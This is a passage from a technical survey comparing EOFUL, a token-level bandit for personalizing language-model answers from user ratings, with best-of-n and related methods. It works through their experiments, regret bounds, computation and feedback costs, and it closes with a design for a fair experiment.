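Shin and colleagues tested EOFUL over 10,000 rounds in this alignment setting, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generate the text and compute the embeddings. Answers had at most 30 tokens, each chosen from the 15 most probable candidates at its position. The experiment used γ = 0.8. In the formula above, γ is the weight on the model's probability, but it has the opposite role in an earlier formula in the paper.

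The queries came from 20 templates about a software engineer in New York, filled in with one of 20 interests such as tennis or dog training. There were therefore at most 400 different queries, and each appeared at least 25 times on average. A simulated user rated the answers. It had a weight of 0.5 on each of the 4,096 embedding coordinates, so the preference part of the utility was half the sum of the coordinates.

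They compared EOFUL with greedy decoding from the frozen model and with a baseline that used a wrong preference vector, with every weight set to −0.5. The plot also showed the theoretical bound at a tenth of its value. EOFUL's cumulative regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. The ratio c, measured by the stated definition, never exceeded 1.25, but as the earlier example shows, this does not establish how large the ratio in the proof was.

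The baselines included neither best-of-n nor any reward-guided method. A useful test would have been to learn the weights from ratings by the same ridge regression, then use them to choose among n complete answers. Without that comparison, we cannot tell from the experiment whether choosing tokens is better than choosing answers. The wrong preference vector is an easy baseline to beat, because it points in exactly the opposite direction to the true one.

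Shin and colleagues also print sample answers with their utilities for two early and two late rounds. "Informed greedy" in the table is a greedy algorithm that is given the true utility.

| Round | Informed greedy | EOFUL | Wrong preference vector | Plain greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.36 | −26.64 | −34.98 | −9.90 |
| 2 | 3.30 | −17.48 | −41.49 | −17.78 |
| 9,999 | −2.99 | −1.57 | 56.36 | −11.06 |
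| 10,000 | 22.87 | 28.34 | −36.90 | 2.68 |

By the last two rounds, EOFUL was well ahead of plain greedy decoding and slightly ahead of informed greedy, whose answers it often matched for the first ten words or more. This is good evidence that it had learned something about the simulated user.

The strangest result is in round 9,999, where the algorithm with the wrong preference vector got the highest utility. Its answer began "Ah-ha! Stuck in front of a screen?" and then broke down into fragments of character codes. If the figure is not a misprint, this nonsensical answer scored 59 points higher than informed greedy's, while most of the printed utilities lie between −42 and 29. In that case, greedy choice was far from optimal for this utility, although Shin and colleagues prove that it is nearly optimal when their assumptions hold. The result also shows that this utility has little to do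 with quality. They acknowledge that the answer with the highest utility may not be the one a user would prefer.

### Poor answers in the early rounds

In the first round, EOFUL's confidence region contains only the zero vector, so every token has an optimistic utility of 0 and the choice among them is arbitrary. The user who asked how to balance work with managing stress received advice on "stress-mangling" that soon fell into a loop. Plain greedy decoding gave a sensible answer to the same query, so for this user EOFUL was worse than no alignment. Shin and colleagues report that EOFUL's early answers are often ungrammatical and repetitive, and attribute its low early utility to the large number of weights it has to learn.

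They also found that EOFUL often learned more slowly than in the main experiment, depending on the settings and on chance. One of these slower runs used only the 10 most probable tokens. They suggest that a short candidate list protects users from bad answers but leaves less room to explore, and that a developer could adjust the list's length over time.

Shin and colleagues' main suggestion is to let a standard alignment method answer the early queries while EOFUL learns from the ratings in the background, and to combine the two later. This would spare early users the worst answers. The confidence region would remain valid, because its guarantee does not depend on how the answers were chosen. But ratings of a standard method's answers mainly reduce uncertainty about similar answers, so EOFUL might still have to explore when it took over. They neither test the combination nor prove a bound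 for it.

### Follow-up work

T-POP, which Qu and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference, is the closest follow-up to EOFUL. It learns from comparisons instead of ratings, so its bonus measures uncertainty about the difference between the two answers it is generating, rather than about a single text, as in EOFUL. T-POP also keeps only the diagonal of its version of Σ, which greatly reduces the computation.

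Two of the T-POP experiments are relevant to EOFUL's design. After 20 comparisons, T-POP scored 0.64 with its own bonus, 0.53 with a bonus for tokens the language model was unsure about, and 0.57 with random sampling at a high temperature. Exploration therefore worked better when it targeted uncertainty about the user. In the second experiment, which varied the number of candidate tokens, the score was 0.642 with 10 candidates, peaked at 0.659 with 20 and fell to 0.633 with 80. This fits Shin and colleagues' suggestion that the candidate list can be too short or too long, although the differences are small.

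*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) studies a related problem in which each round yields one comparison between two complete answers. It assumes linear, bounded token rewards instead of DDMC, and proves a regret bound of d × L^(3/2) × √T, up to constants and logarithms. This bound grows with d at the same rate as the corrected bound for EOFUL, but slightly faster with length. The method trains the language model's policy, so it is not an inference-time method.

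The January 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues treats the tokenized bandit as a way to understand when simple decoding rules such as greedy choice can work. It also describes choosing n adaptively for best-of-n under delayed or preference-based feedback as largely unexplored. T-POP does not fill that gap, since its baselines include beam search of width 16 but not best-of-n.

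## Sample cost and guarantees compared

The choice between best-of-n and a token-level bandit is largely a trade-off between computation and users' time. The table compares the methods on one task, with 30-token answers, n = 16, and 15 candidate tokens at each position, as in the main experiment of Shin and colleagues. As before, ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model, ε_pw is its pairwise error, and C is the coverage coefficient.

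| Method | Needed in advance | Learned from users | Cost of one answer | Guarantee | Main assumptions | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Reward model | Nothing | 480 tokens, 16 scores | Per-prompt regret of order ε^(2/3) in reward; near-optimal in win rate | Small reward error on π_ref's answers, good coverage, well-chosen n | A large n finds answers that the reward model overrates |
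| Pessimism | Reward model, β | Nothing | Up to 990 tokens, 32 scores | Per-prompt regret of order √(Cε²) for every large enough n | Same, but with a well-chosen β | A poor β makes it too greedy or too cautious |
| Top-quantile | Reward model, M | Nothing | 480 tokens, 16 scores | Win-rate regret of order E_M + M × ε_pw + 1/n | Small pairwise error, well-chosen M | Ignores how much better one answer is than another |
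| Token guidance | Reward model or prefix scorer | Nothing | 30 tokens, with 450 reward calls (ARGS) or 30 scorer calls (controlled decoding) | None for ARGS; tokenwise optimum for controlled decoding | Exact values for unfinished text | Small errors add up over many tokens |
| Adaptive stopping | Reward model, price per draw | Nothing | About 310 to 410 tokens, 10 to 14 scores | Near-optimal score minus sampling cost | Scores follow a known type of distribution | Returns overrated answers, and users wait longer |
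| EOFUL | Embedding function | d weights, from one rating per answer | 30 tokens, up to 450 embeddings | Cumulative regret of order c × L × d × √T × log T | Linear utility, DDMC, small deviation, bounded c | Poor early answers; blind to whatever the embedding misses |
| GreedyETC | List of candidate tokens | One answer, from N ratings per candidate token | No evaluations, but up to 450 × N test answers in all | Cumulative regret of order V × L × T^(2/3) × (log T)^(1/3) | Same query every round, DDMC, small deviation | Many users receive fragments |

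### Computation for one answer

EOFUL's embedding is an average over the text's tokens, so if the software caches earlier computation, each candidate requires processing only one more token, for a total of 450 tokens across 450 evaluations. Best-of-16 generates 480 tokens and the reward model then reads the same 480, so if the two models are the same size, it processes about twice as many tokens as EOFUL.

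EOFUL also calculates an uncertainty bonus for each candidate. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the 450 bonuses take about 7.5 billion multiplications, roughly what an 8-billion-parameter model needs to process one token. Waiting times are similar too, at about 30 sequential steps each, because best-of-16 can generate its 16 answers in parallel and EOFUL can evaluate its 15 candidates in parallel.

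All this depends on a short candidate list. With a full vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 30-token answer would require up to 1.5 million embeddings. If the embedding function had to process each text from the start, even 15 candidates per position would mean processing about 7,000 tokens, not counting the query.

The selection rules use more tokens when they draw as many samples as their guarantees require. In the earlier example with C = 10, ε = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1, the two terms of the best-of-n bound balance at about n = 71, which takes 2,130 tokens. Pessimism needs about 450 draws to set its cutoff and up to 450 more for rejection sampling, for a total of up to 27,000 tokens. This lowers the bound on regret from 0.84 to 0.47.

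Adaptive stopping saves tokens but makes the user wait longer. The stopping rule of Kalayci and colleagues needed 15% to 35% fewer answers than a fixed n at demanding quality targets. If that saving carried over to n = 16, the rule would draw 10 to 14 answers on average. But it draws them one after another rather than in parallel, so a user would wait for 310 to 410 steps instead of 30.

Best-of-n generates n answers for every prompt, however many prompts it has already handled. EOFUL's computation doesn't fall with experience either, because it still has to embed every candidate after it has learned the weights. GreedyETC's computation does fall, because it eventually returns one stored answer. However, it only handles a single repeated query, and best-of-n could store its answer to such a query too.

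### How many ratings the bandit bounds require

For utilities between 0 and 1, a bound on cumulative regret is informative only once it falls below T. The table shows when this happens for L = 30, V = 15 and c = 1.25, with every unspecified constant set to 1. The last column shows when the bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 per round, which is more useful. For EOFUL, the printed bound is the one in the theorem, and the corrected bound includes the factor the proof omits.

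| Bound | Rounds until it falls below 1 per round | Rounds until it falls below 0.1 per round |
|---|---|---|
| GreedyETC | 2 billion | 2.6 trillion |
| EOFUL, d = 4,096, printed | 106 million | 13 billion |
| EOFUL, d = 4,096, corrected | 22 trillion | 3,000 trillion |
| EOFUL, d = 16, printed | 280,000 | 39 million |
| EOFUL, d = 16, corrected | 125 million | 20 billion |

Someone who asks an assistant 20 questions a day and rates every answer gives 7,300 ratings a year. Even the most favourable entry in the table, 280,000 rounds, would take that person more than 38 years. Pooling ratings from many users would be quicker, but the algorithm would then learn one set of weights for all of them.

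GreedyETC's figure is partly due to the choice of N. If N is chosen to best balance exploration against the risk of a wrong choice, and the constants are taken from the proof instead of set to 1, the bound falls below 1 per round after about 435 million rounds.

These are upper bounds, and actual learning may be much faster. EOFUL was well ahead of plain greedy decoding by the end of its 10,000-round experiment, when none of these bounds guaranteed anything. A simple calculation suggests how much faster learning could be. If utility is linear in an embedding of 16 numbers, ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the rated answers vary in all 16 directions, ordinary regression on 1,600 ratings predicts the utility of similar answers to within about 0.01. With 4,096 numbers, the same accuracy takes about 410,000 ratings, so reducing the size of the embedding matters under this calculation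 as well as under the bounds.

For the reward models that have been measured, Sriraman and Block's win-rate bound is also vacuous once more than a few answers are sampled, so we cannot tell from either theory which method gives better answers in practice.

### The labels behind a reward model

Best-of-n needs no new feedback only because it relies on feedback collected earlier. In the experiments of Asghari and colleagues, the conventional RLHF pipeline used 200,000 comparisons from a simulated judge. Buying that many from people would be expensive. But spread over 10 million prompts, it comes to one comparison per 50 prompts, whereas EOFUL needs a rating for every prompt it learns from.

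Giving EOFUL the same number of ratings would not produce a guarantee. After T = 200,000 rounds, even the printed bound with d = 16 is about 234,000, which exceeds T. Matching the counts also equalizes feedback only roughly, because a rating can measure how good an answer is, while a comparison only identifies the better of two.

A shared reward model cannot adapt to a user whose preferences differ from its scores, and none of these counts measure that limitation. Suppose 60% of users like short answers and 40% like long ones, and a reward model trained on all of them scores answers by brevity. For a user who likes brevity, best-of-16 has a win rate of 16/17, or 94%, against a fresh draw. For a user with the opposite taste, it always returns the worst of the 16 answers, with a win rate of 6%. The average across all users is 59%. A larger n would please the first group slightly more and the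 second slightly less, and no number of prompts would change how the reward model ranks answers.

### Putting regret on one scale

Huang and colleagues measure regret against a chosen better policy, while Shin and colleagues measure it against the best possible answer. Because the benchmarks differ, the method with the lower regret can actually perform worse.

Suppose the best answer to each of 10,000 prompts has a utility of 0.95, the comparator policy averages 0.80, and best-of-16 averages 0.75. Best-of-16 then has a regret of 0.05 per prompt against the comparator, or 500 in total. A bandit with a cumulative regret of 1,500 against the best answers averages 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80, so it outperforms best-of-16 even though its regret figure is 1,000 higher. Measured against the best answers, best-of-16 has a total regret of 2,000, which is 500 more than the bandit's.

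If the per-prompt figure is a win rate, the subtraction is meaningless without a rule for converting win rates into utility. Subtracting the regret bounds does not help either, because each is an upper bound under its own assumptions, and the difference between two upper bounds does not limit the difference between the actual values.

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Test-Time Personalization*, split the shortfall in a way that makes the comparison easier:

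best possible utility − utility of the returned answer = generation gap + selection gap

The generation gap is the difference between the best possible answer and the best of the n answers drawn. The selection gap is the difference between the best answer drawn and the one returned. In the example, if the best of 16 draws averages 0.85, both gaps are 0.10. Drawing more answers reduces the generation gap, but only better knowledge of the user's preferences reliably reduces the selection gap.

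With a fixed reward model, neither gap shrinks with experience, so the total shortfall of best-of-n grows in proportion to T. EOFUL chooses tokens rather than complete answers, so it can in principle produce an answer that would almost never appear among 16 draws. Restricting it to 15 candidate tokens brings back a generation gap, though probably a much smaller one.

A shared benchmark makes it possible to calculate when a bandit breaks even with best-of-n. If best-of-n loses g per prompt and the bandit's cumulative regret is a√T, the bandit has the lower total loss after (a/g)² rounds. With g = 0.2 and a = 30, that is 22,500 rounds. The bandit's latest answers are better after a quarter of those, 5,625 rounds, and the rest make up for its early losses. A better reward model lowers g and so delays break-even, with half the g requiring four times as many rounds. The printed EOFUL bound for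 d = 16, taken at face value, would put break-even at about 9 million rounds for g = 0.2. If DDMC fails in a way that makes the bandit lose more than g on every prompt, the bandit never breaks even.

Whether a method receives feedback also determines how it should treat uncertainty. Best-of-n with a fixed reward model gets no feedback when it returns an overrated answer, so it will make the same mistake on the next similar prompt. Pessimism, which avoids answers whose scores could be badly wrong, is therefore sensible. EOFUL deliberately tries such answers because it receives a rating afterward. If the answer was overrated, the rating lowers EOFUL's estimate for similar answers, so one user gets a poor answer but later choices improve.

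### Learning the reward while sampling whole answers

These strengths can be combined by drawing n complete answers, returning one of them and learning from the user's rating. Ma and colleagues' algorithm, (BTN)², does this without training a reward model. It treats each answer as a point in an embedding space and estimates its utility by averaging the ratings of the k nearest answers the user has already rated. To that average it adds

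B × (distance to the k-th neighbour) + √(ℓ/k)

where B and ℓ are tuning parameters. The first term allows for the neighbours being different from the candidate, and the second for noise in their ratings. The algorithm picks the k that makes this sum smallest, separately for each candidate, and returns the candidate with the highest total.

Suppose one candidate has nine rated neighbours within a distance of 0.1, with an average rating of 0.6. Another has a single rated neighbour, at a distance of 0.3, with a rating of 0.5. With B = 1 and ℓ = 0.09, the first candidate scores 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8 and the second scores 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1. The algorithm returns the second candidate, whose estimated rating is less certain.

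Every candidate comes from π_ref, so the early answers are at least ordinary, unlike EOFUL's repetitive text. The method assumes that utility changes gradually across the embedding space, that π_ref's answers cover that space reasonably evenly, and that their utilities are not bunched too closely. The first assumption fails if a sentence and its negation have almost the same embedding, which is also a problem for EOFUL. The method doesn't need DDMC, small deviation or a reward for unfinished text.

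Ma and colleagues prove that the total selection gap is at most the smaller of

(nT)^((d+1−b)/(d+2)) and T^((d+1−b)/(d+2−b))

up to constants and logarithms, and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Here d is the dimension of the space, and b, between 0 and 1, is larger when utilities are less bunched. For d = 4, b = 1, n = 16 and T = 10,000, the bound is about 1,585, or 0.16 per round. For d = 4,096 it is 0.998 per round, so it guarantees almost nothing. The result is useful only if the answers lie close to a surface of far fewer dimensions than the full embedding. Ma and colleagues prove that the same bound then holds with the smaller dimension, and cite evidence that language models' representations have such structure.

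Their bound on the generation gap is of order n^(−1/d), which for d = 4 and n = 16 is 0.5 per prompt, three times the selection gap. In this example, drawing more answers lowers the combined bound until n reaches about 1,585, after which further draws don't change its rate. A batch that size is much larger than most developers would pay for, so the number of answers drawn may be a tighter limit than the number of ratings.

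Pooling ratings from users with similar tastes speeds up learning. Ma and colleagues first show each user randomly chosen answers, then group users who would pick the same winners from the same candidates. Two users can share a group even if one consistently gives higher ratings. With d = 4 and b = 1, correctly grouping 32 users halves the bound on their average selection gap once n is large enough. But a user with strong preferences can get a worse guarantee from pooling than from their own ratings alone if the others in the group have weak preferences.

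Ma and colleagues report that their methods outperformed existing ones on a question-answering benchmark with constructed user preferences. Such preferences may follow the embedding more closely than real ones do.

For GreedyETC's setting, in which every user sends the same query, an even simpler hybrid draws 16 answers once and runs UCB1 on them as 16 arms. Utility here is the chance that a user prefers an answer to a fresh draw from π_ref, and each user can give feedback by comparing the two. If there are no ties, the best of the 16 has an average win rate of 16/17, so the generation gap is 1/17 per round. UCB1's total regret against the best of the 16 is of order √(16 × T × log T). With the constant set to 1, this bound falls below T after about 70 rounds, compared with 2 billion for GreedyETC.

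Over 10,000 rounds, the two gaps add up to about 588 + 1,214 = 1,802, or 0.18 per round, even against a hypothetical answer that always wins. GreedyETC would still be testing its first token at that point. The hybrid would lose more in absolute utility if one answer in a million were far better than the rest, because 16 draws would almost certainly miss it. GreedyETC could reach that answer if each of the answer's openings also received the highest average rating.

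Qu and colleagues' T-POP applies the same idea to token guidance, with a reward network that learns from a user's comparisons. The network trains in the background while the system keeps answering with the previous version, so users don't have to wait. A reward learned this way is still open to reward hacking. When Qu and colleagues raised the weight on the learned reward, scores peaked at a weight of 1 and declined noticeably at 2 and 5. They attribute the decline to guidance that favours reward over coherence.

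Giving the bandit fewer options also reduces the feedback it needs. *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (2026) prepares a small set of personas for each user from past context, and a dueling bandit chooses among them. In each round, the algorithm generates one response with the persona that currently looks best and another with a challenger, and the user picks one. With ten personas there are ten arms, whatever the length of the answers. The method cannot learn a preference that none of the personas covers, and it assumes that the user's tastes stay stable during a short session.

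A developer who already has a general reward model could add its score to the embedding as one more number. The algorithm could then start with a high weight on that score, choose among n complete answers, and shift weight to the user's preferences as ratings arrive. This would avoid the poor early answers that led Shin and colleagues to suggest running a standard alignment method first. The algorithm also would not need DDMC, because it would compare only complete answers.

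### A fair experiment

No known experiment directly compares EOFUL or GreedyETC with best-of-n. The closest is the T-POP experiment, in which T-POP had an average score of 0.52 and beam search of width 16 had 0.38. But beam search keeps the 16 most probable partial texts and uses no reward, so the result doesn't show how T-POP would compare with using a learned reward to choose among 16 answers.

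A fair test for EOFUL would give the same users and the same frozen language model to five systems:

- EOFUL with 15 candidate tokens.
- Best-of-16 that learns its weights by the same ridge regression and adds the same uncertainty bonus, but applies them only to complete answers.
- Greedy token selection with weights learned from ratings but no bonus.
- Best-of-16 with a ready-made reward model.
- A single draw from the language model.

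The comparison between EOFUL and best-of-16 matters most, because they differ only in whether they choose tokens or whole answers. If they performed equally well, any improvement would come from learning the user's preferences, not from choosing individual tokens. They also require similar amounts of computation. Best-of-16 can reuse the vectors that the model computed while writing, so it needs no separate reward model and processes 480 tokens, compared with 450 for EOFUL.

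Each learning system should receive the same number of ratings, for example 50, then 500, then 5,000. The results should include the ready-made reward model and count its training labels separately, since it would otherwise seem to have needed none. A second round could give every system that reward model's score as an additional input, to test how much personal feedback adds to it.

The experiment should report total utility over all rounds, which accounts for utility lost to exploration, and quality on new queries after learning stops. It should also report the worst early answers, because a few users can receive gibberish even when the average is good. EOFUL's results varied considerably between runs, so the experiment needs several runs with different random seeds.

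In the T-POP experiments, GPT-4o both played the user and judged the win rates, though Qu and colleagues also checked the results with other models. Real users should rate the answers during learning, then judge the final comparison without knowing which system wrote each answer. An 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from an even split requires about 800 independent comparisons, so 100 prompts would be far too few.

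Simulated users would still be useful for testing the theory. One could satisfy DDMC and small deviation, while another could reverse its rating whenever a "not" changes the advice. If EOFUL did better than the learned best-of-16 for the first user but worse for the second, the second user's violation of the assumptions would be the likely reason. If EOFUL did worse for both, the way it explores would more likely be the problem.
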